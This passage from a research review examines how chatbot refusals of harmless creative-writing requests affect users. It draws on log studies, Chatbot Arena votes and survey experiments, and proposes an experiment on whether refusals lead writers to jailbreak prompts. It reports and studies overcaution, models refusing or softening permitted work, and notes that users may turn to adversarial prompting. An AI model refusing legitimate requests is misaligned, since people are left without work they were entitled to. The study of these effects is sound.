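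The quantity of interest is

effect = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over the conversations that met a refusal

where Y₁ is 1 if the user writes again after the refusal and 0 if not, and Y₀ is what the same user would have done after an answer. Nobody can observe Y₀ for these users, so the matched conversations stand in for it. If 60% of users wrote again after a refusal and 70% of their matches did so after an answer, the effect would be −10 percentage points.

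Thirteen cases, each consisting of one model on one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six, including the base version of Llama 13B, showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was positive, at 8.2 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate drop. Kireyev traced the positive estimate to users who kept retrying refused requests.

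So a refusal clearly drove people away in about half of the cases and never clearly led them to keep trying. This counts against the third claim but doesn't refute it. Any further message counted as staying, including a polite correction, a jailbreak or an empty message, while opening a new chat counted as leaving. Since nearly all the linked story prompts in WildChat were in separate conversations, some of the people who seemed to leave had probably taken the same request to a new chat. The prompts also showed some sign of risk, so the estimates cover many requests that a model had good reason to refuse.

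A much smaller study gives a closer view of whether users rephrase or give up. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates (10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024). The refusals they describe were about ability, as when ChatGPT said it couldn't browse the web or had no personal experience.

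One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why "you" are qualified to be a community assistant in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no qualifications or experiences. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, then asked for a sample answer and got one. Another student wanted ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When it said it couldn't see the images, the student called it a "dumbass" and left.

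Neither student did anything adversarial, but the one who reworded the request would have had to answer yes to Grosse and Ebert's question and join the 231 people counted as jailbreakers.

Ammari and colleagues also found that students tended to send fewer messages after weeks with more of these stated limitations, yet students who saw more of them went on using ChatGPT for longer. The second finding is weak evidence because the analysis fitted 23 factors to only 36 students. It still suggests that a refusal can put someone off for a while without making them abandon the chatbot.

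### How people judge a refusal

The third claim requires at least that people dislike refusals, and they do. Pasch studied about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and choose the better one. Kireyev reports that answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, against 36% otherwise. Pasch didn't adjust for differences between refused and answered prompts, so some of the gap may have other causes. The site also makes it easy to switch models. The rival answer is already on the screen, so a voter who prefers it doesn't need to argue with the model that refused.

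The form of the refusal matters a good deal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans eight exchanges each and asked for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. Each exchange came with a motive, either innocent or malicious. For example, the participant might want classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book, or want jokes that could be turned against a particular group. The researchers had prepared five kinds of reply:

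- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of something related
- "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least, and their assigned motive made little difference. Partial compliance lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine models tested used this kind of refusal least often, and reward models frequently ranked it last.

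This supports the idea behind OpenAI's safe completions, but Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that looks cooperative, is deliberately vague and contains no explicit refusal. Their participants were role-playing and didn't need the missing details, so the good ratings show that people find such replies less unpleasant, but they don't show that the replies give people more control.

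Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that people may even prefer a wrong answer to none. They gave 599 Americans 18 factual questions with prepared replies. Some replies were correct and some were false, and in most versions of the experiment two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with a refusal that gave a reason |
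|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was small and could have been chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. If the same is true of fiction, a writer may be happier with a softened villain than with a refusal, and less likely to do anything about it.

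Participants disliked the refusals, but they gave the chatbot about the same overall rating whether it refused zero, two or four questions. However, the chatbot refused for lack of knowledge, giving reasons such as conflicting information. Being told that a request is harmful may feel quite different. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't rephrase them, so the experiment can't show what they would have done after a refusal.

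The reason a model gives for refusing may also affect what people do next. In the study of 3,200 answers to harmful requests, Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models justified their refusals by calling the request harmful or wrong, rather than by citing company rules or a lack of ability. They suggest, but didn't test on users, that this choice may influence whether people change what they are asking for, lose trust in the model or just reword the request. A novelist who is told that a threat is unethical can make the obvious and honest reply that the threat is fictional, which is a way of rewording the request.

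### Adversarial prompts when nothing was refused

Users who ask for a loan shark character and get a softened version instead of a refusal might also try adversarial wording to get a more convincing villain or a less familiar voice. Grosse and Ebert's survey couldn't show this because people who had never been refused skipped the question.

Some of the jailbreaks that Deshmukh and colleagues found in opening prompts may be attempts to control style or character. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if it tried to override the model's "presumed defaults or restrictions", and sensitive content alone wasn't enough. An instruction to abandon the assistant's usual manner overrides a default, even if the story contains nothing that a developer would forbid. However, the label doesn't separate defaults from restrictions, and the paper doesn't count jailbreaks by purpose.

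What the logs do show is how people usually change a story. The researchers classified 165,846 edits, and these were the most common kinds, with edits to genre and style added for comparison:

| What the user changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Plot | 40% |
| Wording, with no real change to the story | 15% |
| A character's appearance, personality or abilities | 14% |
| Instructions to the model, such as a role or an output format | 11% |
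| Genre, tone or style | 4% |

About 7% of edits were to prompts that already contained a jailbreak instruction. Most people steered their stories by describing what they wanted, as the novelist would by asking for a colder loan shark or a scene set in the bakery after closing time. Many probably weren't dissatisfied with the previous version and just wanted another story of the same kind.

All this editing made the vocabulary of the stories only slightly more distinctive from the first version to the last. The researchers measured this in 600 trees with several revisions in a row, one tree per user, by comparing each story's vocabulary with that of other users' stories. The small change could reflect the uniform style that other studies have found in tuned models. But the vocabulary of the prompts hadn't become more distinctive either, so the users may not have been asking for anything more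 unusual.

People may plausibly jailbreak models to get better style or characters, but there is no direct evidence that they do. This idea would be easier to judge if someone asked users who write jailbreak prompts for harmless stories what they were trying to fix.

### Testing the third claim

None of these studies can settle the third claim. An experiment designed for the purpose could recruit writers with harmless projects of their own and proceed as follows:

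1. When a writer sends a request, the chatbot gives a full answer, a softened answer or a refusal, chosen at random.
2. The researchers follow what the writer does next, including in new conversations and with other companies' models.
3. People who don't know which reply the writer received sort each response into rephrasing, resending, switching, giving up or adversarial prompting.
4. The researchers follow the same writers for several weeks, to see whether those who met refusals start later projects with adversarial prompts.

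The effect of a refusal would be the share of writers who turned to adversarial prompting after being refused, minus the share who did so after a full answer. Comparing softened answers with full answers in the same way would give the effect of losing control without being refused. Following the writers for longer would help show whether people put jailbreaks in their opening prompts out of a habit learned from earlier refusals.

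Kireyev points out that experiments on refusal normally raise an ethical problem, because some participants must receive answers that a developer considers risky. Using harmless requests largely avoids this problem. Unnecessary refusals would disadvantage some writers, but the researchers could give them the full answers afterwards.

A cheaper test could use existing logs. A researcher could find pairs of nearly identical harmless prompts, one refused and one answered, as Kireyev did, and then follow each user's later versions across conversations, as Deshmukh and colleagues did. The outcome would be whether the next version added a jailbreak instruction. The method for linking versions would have to allow for long additions, so that a prompt revised after a refusal wasn't counted as a new story. Kireyev expects the matching method to work for other features that vary by chance, such as hedging,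 so it might also work for softened answers if a program could recognize them reliably.

The main difficulty is that refusals of harmless prompts are rare. If the models refused 1.9% of the roughly 156,000 story prompts without explicit content, they refused about 3,000. Some of the refused prompts won't have been harmless, many won't have a close match that the same model answered, and a few very active users may have written a large share of them.
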